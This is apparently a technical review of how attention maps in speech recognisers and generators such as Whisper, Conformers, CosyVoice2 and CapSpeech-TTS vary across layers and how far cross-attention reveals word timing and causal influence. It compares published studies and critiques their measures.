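Removing random heads for comparison helps to separate general disruption from the loss of a specific function. Huang chose the five GPT-2 heads whose removal most harmed a copying task, then tested them on new examples. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. These heads clearly matter, but removing them also harmed an unrelated arithmetic task. A larger repeat of the experiment found no reliable evidence that they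 matter more for copying than for arithmetic.

Whisper can invent or repeat text when its decoder receives unfamiliar states. Glazer and colleagues passed the output of intermediate encoder layers straight to the decoder, skipping the layers above. Given ordinary speech, the decoder sometimes produced fluent invented text, turning "Yes, I need repose" into "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". With output from layers 27 to 30, it fell into repetition on about 60 percent of the samples. An intervention can therefore cause the faults that researchers are trying to trace. This objection applies less to the repetition head than to most findings, because changing that head made repetition rarer and the experiments included patching from clean speech as well as zeroing.

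## Whether the shapes follow a fixed order from lower to upper layers

Published accounts disagree about the order of shapes from lower to upper layers, and some find no order. If all speech models followed the same order, an analyst could spot a layer whose attention map looked out of place. The meaning of a shape may also depend on its layer, since removing one diagonal head from Whisper's first encoder layer did far more damage than removing any single head from a higher layer.

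*On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* reports that attention becomes more diagonal towards the top of a speech recogniser. Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Musical Properties of a Transformer under Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the opposite trend in a music model. Two studies of speech generators describe three stages. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MegaTTS 3*, examine a model that turns random noise into speech over several steps. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* (2025) examines CosyVoice2, a language model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens.

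| Model | Training objective | Measure | Trend from lower to upper layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer recogniser | transcription, with a decoder and CTC | centrality-based diagonality, raw weights | rises from 0.575 to 0.925, with a dip at layers 9 and 10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 16-layer Conformer recogniser | transcription, with CTC only | cumulative diagonality, raw weights without silence | less diagonal in layers 1 to 8, more diagonal in 9 to 16 | Shim and colleagues |
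| 12-layer speech translation encoder | transcription, then translation, with a decoder only | corrected contributions | diffuse in layers 1 to 3, then local, with a wider band near the top | Alastruey and colleagues |
| 12-layer Mockingjay | reconstruction of hidden frames | class by rank, raw weights | all shapes spread evenly | Yang and colleagues |
| 3-layer TERA, English | reconstruction of altered sound | the same three scores | strongest global heads at the bottom, strongest diagonal heads above | Gopinath and Rodriguez |
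| 3-layer TERA, Turkish | reconstruction of altered sound | the same three scores | no clear order | Gopinath and Rodriguez |
| 12-layer music model | matching excerpts from the same piece | inspection of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 | local, then stripes across the whole map | Kong and colleagues |
| MegaTTS 3 | generating speech from text and a voice sample | inspection | feature extraction, alignment of text and speech, refinement | Jiang and colleagues |
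| CosyVoice2, 24 layers | generating speech tokens from text | inspection | global, then some alignment heads, then local | *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* |

Most of these models differ in several ways at once, so comparing two rows rarely identifies a cause. Recording length undermined some of the earlier comparisons between models, but it is less of a problem when comparing layers within one model. All layers process the same recordings, so length alone can't create a trend across them unless the frame rate changes between layers, as it does in Granite.

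### Two jumps instead of a steady rise

The rise in the 12-layer recogniser is less gradual than its end points suggest. Zhang and colleagues give the score of every head, averaged over a test set of read speech:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four heads | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
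| Most diagonal head | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Least diagonal head | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The average diagonality score jumps between layers 5 and 6, stays between 0.80 and 0.84 up to layer 11, and jumps again at layer 12. The first jump comes from two heads in layer 6 that are almost perfectly diagonal, one of which is the most diagonal head in the encoder. The other two heads in that layer score about the same as those in layer 5. All four heads are strongly diagonal only in layer 12, so the claim that the upper layers are local fits that layer but describes layers 7 to 11 poorly.

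The dip in diagonality at layers 9 and 10 comes from a single trained model and is about 0.04, which is small compared with the differences of around 0.25 between heads in the same layer. In a six-layer version, diagonality also tends to rise toward the upper layers, but it peaks in layer 5, and one head in the first layer scores 0.979.

Shim and colleagues point out that the earlier study treated the pattern as a gradual increase, whereas they see two distinct groups of layers. The head scores partly support the two-group view, since the first jump also comes near the middle of the encoder, after layer 5 of 12 compared with layer 8 of 16.

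Two of the researchers' choices could have affected the result, but neither is likely to have created the break. They removed silent frames before scoring, but report that silence drew attention in both groups of layers. They also trained with weak-attention suppression, which sets small attention weights to zero. In the recogniser studied in *Weak-Attention Suppression For Transformer Based Speech Recognition*, this removed roughly ten times as much attention in layer 1 as in layer 12. Since much of the attention removed in the lower layers went to distant frames, the method should make those layers look more diagonal and the break smaller.

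### A wider band can score as more diagonal

The finding for the speech translation encoder seems to conflict with those for the recognisers, because Alastruey and colleagues conclude that its last layers need more context. Model design can't easily explain the difference, because their model and the one Zhang and colleagues studied both have 12 encoder layers, six decoder layers, four attention heads, 256-dimensional vectors and sinusoidal position encodings. The main differences are the data, the added CTC loss in the recogniser, and how the researchers measured attention.

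The measure probably accounts for much of the disagreement. For English to German, Alastruey and colleagues report two numbers per layer, the width of the band around the diagonal that holds the relevant contributions and the share of all contributions outside it:

| Layer | Width of the band, in frames | Share outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | 23% |
| 8 | 11 | 18% |
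| 12 | 21 | 16% |

From layer 4 up, the band gets wider while the share of contributions outside it tends to fall. A distance-based score depends mostly on that share, because those contributions are much farther away. Suppose 65 percent of contributions lie on the main diagonal, as in this model, and everything outside the band spreads evenly over a recording of 166 frames, the average length in their data. The average distance is then about 21 frames in layer 1, 13 in layer 4 and 11 in layer 12. Layer 12 would score as more diagonal than layer 4 although its band is four times as wide, so both studies could be right about the top of the encoder.

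Band width is unreliable by itself. Layer 3 has the narrowest band in the model, yet it is one of the most diffuse layers. The procedure widens the band until it reaches a long run of weak diagonals, so it also stops early when contributions are weak everywhere. Alastruey and colleagues avoided misreading the width by also looking at the share of contributions outside the band.

The widths also vary between language pairs, although the three models have the same design and objective. Layer 5 has a band of 5 frames for German, 7 for Spanish and 17 for Italian. All three models have wide bands near the top, but the narrow bands in the middle are consistent only in layer 4.

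Neither study scored the same model with both raw weights and contributions. The French homophone experiment did apply raw and corrected measures to the same models, and the corrected measures showed a trend across layers that the raw weights did not, at least for attention to a particular word.

### What the training objective requires

A speech recogniser must track when each sound occurred, whereas a model that summarises a whole recording can discard the timing. This suggests that the training objective determines how local attention becomes in the top layers.

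The best controlled evidence in speech comes from Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*. They trained the same six-layer transformer on the same recordings for three tasks, which were to predict the pitch, the phoneme or the word at each frame. Instead of inspecting attention, they measured how strongly a small change in input frame $x_\tau$ affects the vector $h_t$ in a given layer, and averaged this by the offset $\sigma$ between the two frames:

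$$S(\sigma)\propto\sum_t\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t+\sigma}}\right\rVert_F,\qquad \sum_\sigma S(\sigma)=1,\qquad \text{contextualisation}=1-S(0).$$

The double bars with subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the sums run over five seconds on either side of the frame. Contextualisation is 0 if only the frame's own sound matters and approaches 1 if that sound has almost no influence.

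At the top layer, the models used the least context to predict pitch, more to predict phonemes, and the most to predict words. Their design and data were the same, so the task very likely caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether attention gets wider or narrower from layer to layer.

Meng and colleagues measured contextualisation at every layer of three 12-layer self-supervised encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. It increased up to layer 7 and then levelled off. An untrained encoder stayed much less contextualised, so the effect comes mainly from training. The measure is cumulative, tracking influence from the first transformer layer's input up to the layer in question, so the plateau implies that layers 8 to 12 add little influence from other frames. Those layers could have local heads, or wide heads that contribute little.

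Research on images gives more direct evidence about attention. *Teaching Matters (2022)* reports that average attention distance rises in the later layers of vision transformers trained with labels or by contrast (learning to tell matching images from others), but stays lower in those trained to reconstruct images. Training with labels therefore doesn't always make the top layers attend locally. The upper layers of image classifiers and speech recognisers develop in opposite directions, perhaps because a classifier needs one answer for the whole picture, while a recogniser needs many answers in order.

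The music model fits this explanation. Kong and colleagues trained it to produce similar summaries of two 4-second excerpts from the same piece. They applied the training loss only to the class token, an extra position that collects the summary, so training didn't directly reward the model for keeping track of time. By layer 12, its attention had spread across the excerpt.

Kong and colleagues call this attention global and more uniform, but their maps show vertical stripes, so many of these heads are vertical in the terminology used for speech. In one layer 9 head, the stripes also tend to line up with the starts of notes. When the researchers averaged each column of that head's map and marked the peaks, the peaks matched note starts in 30 piano recordings with an F1 score of 0.877, compared with 0.720 for a standard measure of spectral change and 0.501 for an untrained model. They chose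 the head themselves, but they report similar behaviour in many heads of layers 9 and 12 and in models with different random initialisations.

*Aligner-Encoders* describes a recogniser whose encoder must put the text at the front of its output. The encoder's attention is diagonal in layer 4, broad in layer 13 and aligned with the text in layers 14 and 15. This again suggests that the required output influences attention in the upper layers.

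But the objective can't be the whole explanation. Gopinath and Rodriguez trained the Turkish TERA model with the same design and objective as the English one, yet only the English model had a recognisable order. The models differed in language, recordings and random starting values. With so few layers and only one model per language, chance could also have produced the order in English or hidden it in Turkish.

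### Speech generators and Whisper

CosyVoice2 resembles the recognisers in the lower layers, where attention is global, and in the upper layers, where it is local. In the middle layers, some heads link speech tokens to text tokens. The researchers found this pattern by looking at attention maps of a model with 336 heads, and they describe it as a tendency.

For MegaTTS 3, Jiang and colleagues describe the layers' functions more than the shapes of their attention maps. They say the bottom layers extract features, the middle layers align text with speech, and the top layers refine the result. They report that each layer's maps stay the same through all eight generation steps, even though the sound changes from noise to speech. This suggests that each layer has a stable role, but they give no numerical score for the similarity. The model also receives a rough alignment between text and speech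 as input, which may influence how its middle layers develop. Both studies judge the maps by eye, so their three stages are a weak basis for a general rule.

The evidence for Whisper is less direct. *Stride-k Subsampling* compares the similarity of neighbouring vectors before and after the transformer layers. Before these layers in a small Whisper model, similarity falls by 6.5, 6.2, 5.1 and 3.3 percent as the distance between vectors grows, one frame at a time, from one frame to five. At the output of the largest model, it falls by 14.0 percent in the first step and 11.3 in the second, then by only 5.1, 1.5 and 0.5 percent. The paper reports the same two patterns at every model size. The encoder therefore spreads shared information across several neighbouring frames, but the comparison can't show which layers do this because it only measures similarity before and after all of them.

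Glazer and colleagues also skipped the upper encoder layers of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Any of its last five encoder layers gives accurate transcripts, while its earlier layers do much worse. In Whisper, layers 27 to 30 do not give accurate transcripts. These results show which layers produce vectors a decoder can use, but those layers don't have to be where the attention maps change shape.

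### Convolution beside attention

Attention is less needed for combining neighbouring sounds if a convolution already does so. The best evidence is that attention in the two-branch encoder of *Branchformer* is less diagonal than in an ordinary transformer. The two models are similar in size and use the same task and data, but the added convolutional branch is not the only difference between them.

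One version of Branchformer learns how much weight to give its attention and convolution branches. The lowest layers alternate between the two, a run of later layers relies mainly on attention, and the last few rely on convolution. This held for encoders of 24 and 36 layers, and for both Mandarin and English. The learned weights therefore favour wide context before the end of the encoder and local context at the end. This makes the dip at layers 9 and 10 of the plain recogniser, followed by its very diagonal top layer, seem slightly less likely to be due to chance.

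Like attention weights, the branch weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. But another experiment also suggests that order matters. Six Conformer layers followed by 12 Branchformer layers gave a character error rate of 4.47 percent, and the reverse order gave 4.57 percent. The difference is small, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

Shim and colleagues believe that convolution may steer a Conformer towards local information early in training but hardly changes the role of attention. Attention in the upper layers of their model is diagonal despite the convolution. Convolution therefore seems to reduce local attention without determining which layers contain the remaining local heads.

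A larger comparison of designs comes from Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*. They trained linear classifiers on each layer of 24 encoders and noted where each property of speech was easiest to identify. For phonemes this was 21 percent of the way up in Conformers, on average, and 49 percent in transformers. Roll and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture, but 12 of their 17 transformers are versions of Whisper. Their results for individual models allow a finer comparison:

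| Group | Number of models | Average depth at which phonemes are easiest to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Conformers | 7 | 21% |
| Whisper | 12 | 57% |
| Self-supervised transformers | 4 | 17% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 1 | 90% |

The self-supervised transformers peak slightly earlier than the Conformers, so convolution alone can't explain Whisper's late peak. The closest match in the study is between wav2vec 2.0, which peaks at 1 percent, and a version of it with Conformer layers, which peaks at 6 percent. For phonemes, the training method seems to matter at least as much as the architecture.

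The position of a peak can also vary a lot between similar models, from 25 percent in the first large Whisper model to 80 percent in the second. This may happen when several layers perform almost equally well, because a tiny difference then decides which one counts as the peak. These classifiers show which layers make phonemes easy to identify, and a layer can do that without having diagonal attention.

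### How much of the sound training hides

The cleanest comparison of hidden-span lengths comes from Yang and colleagues, whose three models differed only in that length. The models with longer spans had more global heads, and the model with the shortest spans had the most diagonal ones, so longer spans evidently make heads attend farther away. But the researchers describe all three kinds of head as spread quite evenly over the layers. Span length therefore changed how many heads had each shape without producing an obvious order.

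The ranking method probably didn't hide a strong order, because if the upper layers were much more diagonal, their heads would fill the top of the diagonality list. It could still hide a weaker trend, since the paper doesn't give average scores by layer. With only one model for each span, we also can't tell how much the mix of heads would vary between training runs.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

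The effect of the measure is the easiest to test because it needs no new training. Researchers could take one finished recogniser, crop all recordings to the same length, and score every head using both raw weights and contributions. They should report the average distance, the entropy and the width of the band separately. If the top layers have a wider band only in the contributions, measuring raw weights misses it. If both measures show a wider band and a shorter average distance, the apparent conflict between the recogniser and the translation model comes from combining two properties in one score.

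Testing the other explanations requires training the same 12-layer encoder on the same recordings with different objectives, each with and without convolution. Five suitable objectives would be CTC, transcription with a decoder only, reconstruction with hidden spans of three frames, reconstruction with hidden spans of nine frames, and matching excerpts through a single summary vector. This gives ten kinds of model. Five random starts for each would make 50 models, which is feasible if they are small.

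If the objective determines the order, then with or without convolution, the upper layers should be local in the CTC models and global or vertical in the summary models. If convolution determines it, adding convolution should change which layers are local under every objective. If the hidden span affects the order, the two groups of reconstruction models should differ in their order. If the order varies between random starts within the same group, many of the published trends may describe individual models more than types of model.

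## Whether a map shows which sound led to which word

In a recogniser that writes its transcript piece by piece, the cross-attention map links text to sound directly. A transcript lists words in the order the speaker said them, so if the decoder takes each word from the sound of that word, the bright cells should move later in the recording from one row to the next. When the text runs up the page, these cells form a rising path, which researchers read as an alignment, a record of when the speaker said each word.

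Working systems rely on attention maps to show which sound led to which word. Whisper derives its word timestamps from cross-attention. *NPUsper* (2026), which adapts Whisper to mobile devices, treats the mean map of the final decoder layer as showing which audio frames contribute to each piece of text. It stops decoding when the map suggests that Whisper is generating words that were not spoken.

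This reading combines a claim about when a word was spoken with a claim about what caused the model to output it, and one can be true without the other. In the French homophone example, the sound of *livres* shows when the word was spoken, but its plural spelling comes from the earlier word *les*. The encoder has also already mixed information across frames, so a bright cell may not correspond to the original sound.

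### From a bright path to a timestamp

Every row has some weight in every frame, so the software needs a rule for where one word ends and the next begins. The usual rule is dynamic time warping, which finds the best path from the first word and first frame to the last word and last frame without ever moving backwards. In the version that Yeh and colleagues use, $\bar{A}$ is the mean map of the chosen heads, and each cell gets a cost

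$$Q_{i,j}=\min\big(Q_{i-1,j},\,Q_{i,j-1},\,Q_{i-1,j-1}\big)-\frac{\bar{A}[i,j]}{\lVert\bar{A}[:,j]\rVert_2},$$

where $i$ counts pieces of text and $j$ counts frames. Bright cells lower the cost, so the cheapest path follows them. Dividing by the norm of the column means that a frame with little attention overall still counts, as long as one word attends to it more than the others do.

Take two words and five frames, with these weights:

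$$\bar{A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.40&0.10&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.20&0.30&0.40\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the division, the first row becomes 0.99, 0.99, 0.45, 0.16 and 0.12, and the second becomes 0.12, 0.12, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.99. The path with the lowest negated sum of these values stays on the first word until frame 3, moves to the second word there, and stays on it to the end. Its total is −5.30, compared with −4.98 for changing words at frame 2. With frames of 20 milliseconds, the second word starts 40 milliseconds into the recording.

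Time warping produces a full set of timestamps in the right order from any map, including a completely uniform one. Correctly ordered timestamps are therefore no evidence that the map contains an alignment. Checking for one requires comparing the timestamps with the true word boundaries.

### Ten heads out of 384

Yeh and colleagues made this comparison for Whisper medium, whose decoder has 384 cross-attention heads. They counted a word as correct if Whisper recognised it and its predicted end was within a set tolerance of the true end. Whisper normally outputs word pieces, many of which are whole words. They also split Whisper's finished transcript into characters, fed it back through the decoder and used the attention from this second pass.

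| Heads | Text units | F1 on TIMIT, 50 ms | F1 on TIMIT, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the upper half of the layers | word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Preset heads in the Whisper software | word pieces | 41.2 | 67.1 |
| Best single head, chosen using the answer | word pieces | 76.0 | 93.4 |
| Mean of all heads | characters | 42.4 | not given |
| Mean of ten heads chosen by the norm score | characters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
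| Best single head, chosen using the answer | characters | 90.4 | 96.3 |

The rise from 64.0 to 80.7 combines two changes, because the ten-head method also uses characters. Other rows show that each change helps on its own. Using only the ten heads with the highest norm scores, instead of all heads, raises F1 from 42.4 to 80.7 when both methods use characters. Switching from word pieces to characters raises it from 76.0 to 90.4 when both use the best head.

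The score of 90.4 is an upper limit that can't be reached in practice, because finding the best head for each recording requires the true boundaries. Luck may also have raised it, since 384 heads are tried on each short sentence. Still, some heads evidently follow the timing of words. With characters, 20 heads account for the best result in 95 percent of the recordings, whereas luck would spread the best results over all the heads. The best heads come close to the Montreal Forced Aligner, a standard tool that fits a known transcript to the sound and scores 91.0 on the same test.

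The head that the norm score ranked first was never the best one on TIMIT and scored only 35.2 by itself. Five heads together scored 78.2, ten scored 80.7 and twenty scored 75.0, so the method works by averaging a small group in which most heads are good. Yeh and colleagues choose the group separately for each recording because they found no small fixed set that worked consistently.

A fixed choice may work better in other models. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, studied Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser built around a language model, and weighted each of its 448 decoder heads according to how much of the head's attention fell on the true time span of each word. One head in layer 21 received 91 percent of the total weight, and only three others received more than 0.1 percent. This fitting procedure can favour one head over another that is nearly as good, so the result shows that one head is enough to do most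 of the matching between words and times, but not that the others contain no timing information.

Whisper produced the transcript in word pieces, but the more accurate map in the character results comes from a later pass, in which the decoder was given that transcript character by character. The map therefore shows where the decoder attends when it already has the words. It can place them accurately in time without showing how Whisper chose them.

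### 41 milliseconds from a person's boundary

A tolerance of 50 milliseconds is strict compared with earlier work on Whisper, but it is still more than half the length of an average speech sound. In *FA-Bench*, Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the output of 30 systems with hand-marked boundaries. They scored both ends of each word, and they criticise Yeh and colleagues for checking only the end, which can miss a late start. On TIMIT, the large Whisper model's own timestamps were about 150 milliseconds early on average at both ends. Word durations were right to within 16 milliseconds, so checking only durations would have missed the error.

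The size of this offset probably depends on the version of Whisper and the chosen heads. In Whisper medium, the preset heads reach an F1 of 67.1 for word ends with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, which would be impossible if every word end were shifted by 150 milliseconds. Part of the cause may be how Whisper divides text. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) points out that Whisper joins the space before a word to that word, so the attention map can place the word's start in the pause before it. This would explain early starts after pauses, but most words in continuous speech have no pause before them.

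A constant shift is easy to correct, so the remaining error matters more. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, took a fine-tuned large Whisper model, chose the three of its 640 cross-attention heads that best matched boundaries marked by humans on other recordings, and subtracted their constant lag. The resulting boundaries on TIMIT were still off by 41.2 milliseconds on average, compared with 19.1 for the Montreal Forced Aligner. When Zolkepli trained the same model to write the times as part of its output, the error fell to 10.5 milliseconds.

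A further result suggests that much of the precision is lost in the attention map rather than in the encoder. With the encoder frozen and only the decoder trained, the error was 12.3 milliseconds, so the encoder's output must already have contained much more precise word timings than the cross-attention map showed. Some of the gain comes from training on other TIMIT speakers, which taught the model how that corpus marks boundaries. Such small errors are also hard to interpret because people don't agree exactly on where word boundaries fall. Zolkepli cites a study of conversational English in which four transcribers placed the same boundaries 26 milliseconds apart on average.

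### What "half explanation" means

Word boundaries test the claim about timing. Papi and colleagues tested the claim about cause by comparing cross-attention with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input affects each piece of text. Their method divides the spectrogram into small regions of similar energy and blanks out a random half of them, 20,000 times per recording. Each time, it measures how much the model's probabilities for each piece of text change. Regions whose removal changes the probabilities a lot get a high score. Attention has no frequency axis, so the researchers kept only the highest score in each time step for the comparison.

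They made a second set of saliency maps by blanking out vectors in the encoder's output. The encoder has finished mixing information by then, so a mismatch between these maps and cross-attention can't be due to that mixing.

A Pearson correlation compares the two maps cell by cell. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely high values in one map match high values in the other. Across three models, two languages, and both transcription and translation, the attention map averaged over all heads and layers had a correlation of 0.485 to 0.633 with input saliency and 0.519 to 0.752 with encoder-output saliency.

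Papi and colleagues turn these correlations directly into percentages. They say that cross-attention accounts for 49 to 63 percent of input relevance, or about half, and at best 52 to 75 percent of the relevance in the encoder's output. That reading isn't sound, because a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that one map contains half of the other. The usual way to get a share from a correlation is to square it, which gives the proportion of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

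| Compared with | Correlation | Percentage in the paper | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input saliency | 0.485 to 0.633 | 49 to 63% | 24 to 40% |
| Encoder-output saliency | 0.519 to 0.752 | 52 to 75% | 27 to 57% |

Even the squared correlations do not measure the share of relevance that attention captures. If an attention map contained the entire saliency map plus random noise with three times the saliency map's variance, the correlation would be 0.5, although no relevance was missing. Errors in the saliency map also lower the correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may have some. The results support only the conclusion that cross-attention and saliency agree moderately, and agree better when the encoder's mixing is excluded.

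A second test in the same paper removes the frames that a map ranks highest instead of using correlations. The test of LEAF-X does the same, but here a higher score is better. Cross-attention scores 41.2, modestly below the 52.9 of the saliency map without its frequency axis, which is the fairer comparison. The full saliency map scores 91.3, but about three-quarters of its lead over cross-attention comes from information about frequency that no attention map could contain.

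### Why averaging wins one test and loses the other

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether averaging attention heads helps. In Papi and colleagues' smallest model, the best single head correlates with input saliency at 0.521, while the mean of the eight heads in the top decoder layer correlates at 0.588. They suggest that averaging over heads and layers might also make timestamps more robust. But when Yeh and colleagues averaged all the heads in Whisper, F1 was about half what they got with ten selected heads.

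Both studies favour a group of heads over a single one. In Whisper, too, the single head with the highest norm score did badly. The studies differ on whether including the remaining heads does any harm, and the answer depends on the measure used.

A word boundary depends on the exact frame where the path moves from one row to the next. A head that spreads its attention over neighbouring words makes that frame harder to locate. In a saliency map, the same spread may be correct, because neighbouring words can affect the spelling or choice of a word. A saliency map for the plural *livres* should give some weight to *les*, but a timestamp for *livres* that included *les* would be wrong.

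Averaging the heads also raises the correlation for a statistical reason. The eight heads in the top layer correlate with saliency at 0.41 on average. If they all contained the same signal and their errors were independent, the errors would partly cancel, and the mean of the heads would correlate at about 0.79. The mean actually correlates at 0.588, which suggests that the heads share many of their errors, but enough of the errors cancel that the mean still correlates more strongly than any single head.

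One result from Whisper supports this account. When Yeh and colleagues replaced attention with gradients, another estimate of influence, the same time-warping procedure scored 63.2 with word pieces. This is close to the 64.0 for averaged attention and well below the 76.0 for the best head. A map of influence seems to be a mediocre guide to when a word begins or ends. However, the models also differ, since those of Papi and colleagues use 40-millisecond frames and were trained partly with CTC. Neither study scored the same heads on both tests.

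It makes sense to select heads for timestamps and check them against known boundaries, but averaging the upper decoder layers is better for a rough view of which sound mattered. The final layer, which *NPUsper* uses, isn't always the best of these. In the largest model that Papi and colleagues tested, the best layers for saliency were mostly the eighth to tenth of 12.

### Encoders that do the aligning themselves

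In most recognisers, the encoder keeps each sound at roughly its original place in the sequence, and the decoder retrieves it from there. *Aligner-Encoders* describes a design without cross-attention. The encoder's first output position must produce the first word piece, the second position the second piece, and so on, until the model predicts the end of the text. The training loss excludes later positions. For a 10-second recording with 30 word pieces, the encoder must therefore move the information it needs into the first 30 positions.

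The alignment between sound and text appears in layers 14 and 15 of 17. In an example with 12 word pieces, exactly 12 rows attend to points that move steadily through the recording. Layer 15's mean map closely follows the alignment from a transducer, a recogniser that assigns its output to particular frames, especially around pauses. The paper doesn't score either alignment against human-marked boundaries.

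The researchers tested what the map seems to show by freezing the lower layers of the finished encoder and training a transducer on top of them, with a different number of frozen layers each time. The transducer's output then showed where in the sequence the information about each word piece was. The information stayed in its original time order through most of the encoder and moved to the front within a single layer, the same one whose attention map showed the clearest alignment. This answers the usual objection that a column above the first layer may no longer represent its own moment of sound, because in this encoder the time order was still intact just before the layer that did the aligning.

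Lee and Mimura (2026), in *Scaffolding Self-Transduction with Alignment Attention Mask for Aligner-Encoder ASR*, went on to control the alignment. They used a transducer and the correct transcript to estimate $c(t)$, the number of the word piece that belongs to frame $t$. In a few heads of one layer, output position $u$ could then attend freely only to the frames

$$\mathcal{B}_u=\{\,t:\ |u-c(t)|\le b\,\},$$

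with $b=1$. In one version, the mask faded out early in training, so the finished model needed no outside help. In another, an "oracle" version, it stayed on during testing. The researchers also tried a simpler mask, a straight band drawn from only the length of the recording and the number of word pieces in the correct transcript.

| Model | Word error, easier LibriSpeech | Word error, harder LibriSpeech |
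|---|---|---|
| No mask | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Straight band, faded out | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Alignment path, faded out | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Straight band, kept on | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Alignment path, kept on | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Transducer that supplied the path | 2.2% | 5.1% |

The straight band worked best near layer 15 when it was kept on. This agrees with the attention maps in *Aligner-Encoders* and is better evidence than the maps alone, because it comes from applying the band at different layers and measuring the transcripts. The faded mask worked best in layer 17. Lee and Mimura suggest that the effect of a temporary constraint lasts better when the constraint is close to the training loss.

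They conclude that finding the alignment is a major bottleneck for this kind of recogniser. The figure of 1.2 percent probably overstates how much a better alignment could achieve, because the mask comes from the correct transcript and shows the model how many word pieces the transcript has and when each one occurs. That rules out many wrong transcripts before the model has identified any sounds. Giving the model only the number of pieces lowers the error rate from 3.9 to 2.3 percent.

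The faded mask improves a deployable model, but only in a narrow range of cases. On the easier test set, almost all of the gain comes from recordings longer than 17 seconds, where the error rate falls from 11.7 to 9.3 percent. On recordings under 11 seconds, the rate goes from 2.5 to 2.6 percent. The original Aligner-Encoder reached 2.3 percent overall without a mask, after its developers joined some training recordings to make longer ones. Better training data may therefore achieve as much as guiding the attention.

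### Moving the sound

With an ordinary recogniser, a researcher can test the claim about cause by changing the sound as well as the model. Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026), in *When Sounds Turn Heads*, changed both for five audio language models, which answer questions such as when a skidding noise occurs. These models process sound and text as one sequence, so the relevant attention weights are those from the question's words to the audio frames.

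The researchers first looked for heads whose attention changes with the question. For two sounds A and B in the same recording, let $s_{AB}$ be the share of a head's attention to the recording that falls within the time span of A when the question is about B, and define $s_{AA}$, $s_{BA}$ and $s_{BB}$ in the same way. The head's score is

$$\frac{(s_{AA}-s_{AB})+(s_{BB}-s_{BA})}{2}.$$

A head that always attends to the louder sound scores 0, because its attention doesn't depend on the question. The researchers kept the eight highest-scoring heads in each model and ran three more tests on them, with random heads from the same layers for comparison.

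They moved the sound to another place in an artificial mixture, and the heads' attention moved with it in all five models. Blocking the heads' attention to the sound in Qwen2.5-Omni reduced the model's preference for the correct time span over a wrong one by 0.79 in log-probability, compared with 0.09 for random heads. In Voxtral-Mini, the smallest model by parameter count, blocking the heads reduced the preference by only 0.09. They also set the heads' outputs to zero. In 10 of 11 comparisons, this made the generated timestamps worse than removing random heads did, and the difference was clear in seven.

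These heads affect the model's answer, but not all the information in them reaches it. When Woo and colleagues read the time of the sound directly from the attention of the eight heads in Qwen2.5-Omni, the average overlap with the true time span rose from 0.210 to 0.327, where 1 is a perfect match. So even a map that passes causal tests can show the correct time of a sound when the model's output is wrong.

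### One caption word, 600 maps

Speech synthesis reverses the direction, and the question becomes which word affected which sound. CapSpeech-TTS generates speech from a transcript and a caption such as "a calm, deep voice speaking slowly". It starts from noise and refines the result in 24 steps, each of which passes through 25 layers with cross-attention from the sound to the caption. Mathur, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?*, average the heads in every layer at every step, which gives 600 matrices per output, and then average those. The influence of caption word $j$ at frame $t$ becomes

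$$M_j(t)=\frac{1}{25\cdot 24}\sum_{\ell=1}^{25}\sum_{s=1}^{24}\bar{A}^{(\ell,s)}[t,j].$$

Researchers conclude from 3,520 generated recordings that style words such as "calm" act evenly on the whole utterance. The curves for style words have a variance over time of $2.1\times10^{-5}$, about one-ninth of the $19.2\times10^{-5}$ for function words such as "a".

This ratio may only reflect how much attention each kind of word gets. In the layers where each peaks, a function word receives about three times as much weight as a style word, and tripling a curve's height multiplies its variance by nine. The paper also reports two measures that don't depend on height. Entropy over time doesn't differ significantly between the kinds of word, and the ratio of peak to mean is highest for style words, which would make their curves the least even.

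To validate the curves, Mathur and colleagues correlate them with the pitch and energy of the generated speech. The curve for "loud" correlates with energy at 0.64, and they take such matches as a sign that attention ties a word's meaning to its sound. But the curve for "nasal" correlates with energy at 0.67, and nouns such as "voice" and "speaker" correlate with both pitch and energy more strongly than style words do on average. A caption word that gets more attention during speech than during pauses would show the same pattern, whatever the word means.

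The correlations also don't show whether "loud" makes the voice louder, which is the main question. Mathur and colleagues leave interventions, individual heads and comparison with baseline attention patterns to future work. A direct test would keep the transcript and the starting noise fixed, replace "loud" with "quiet", and measure the change in energy. Blocking attention to that word and then, for comparison, to a function word with the same average weight would show how much of the change passes through the cross-attention recorded in the 600 matrices.

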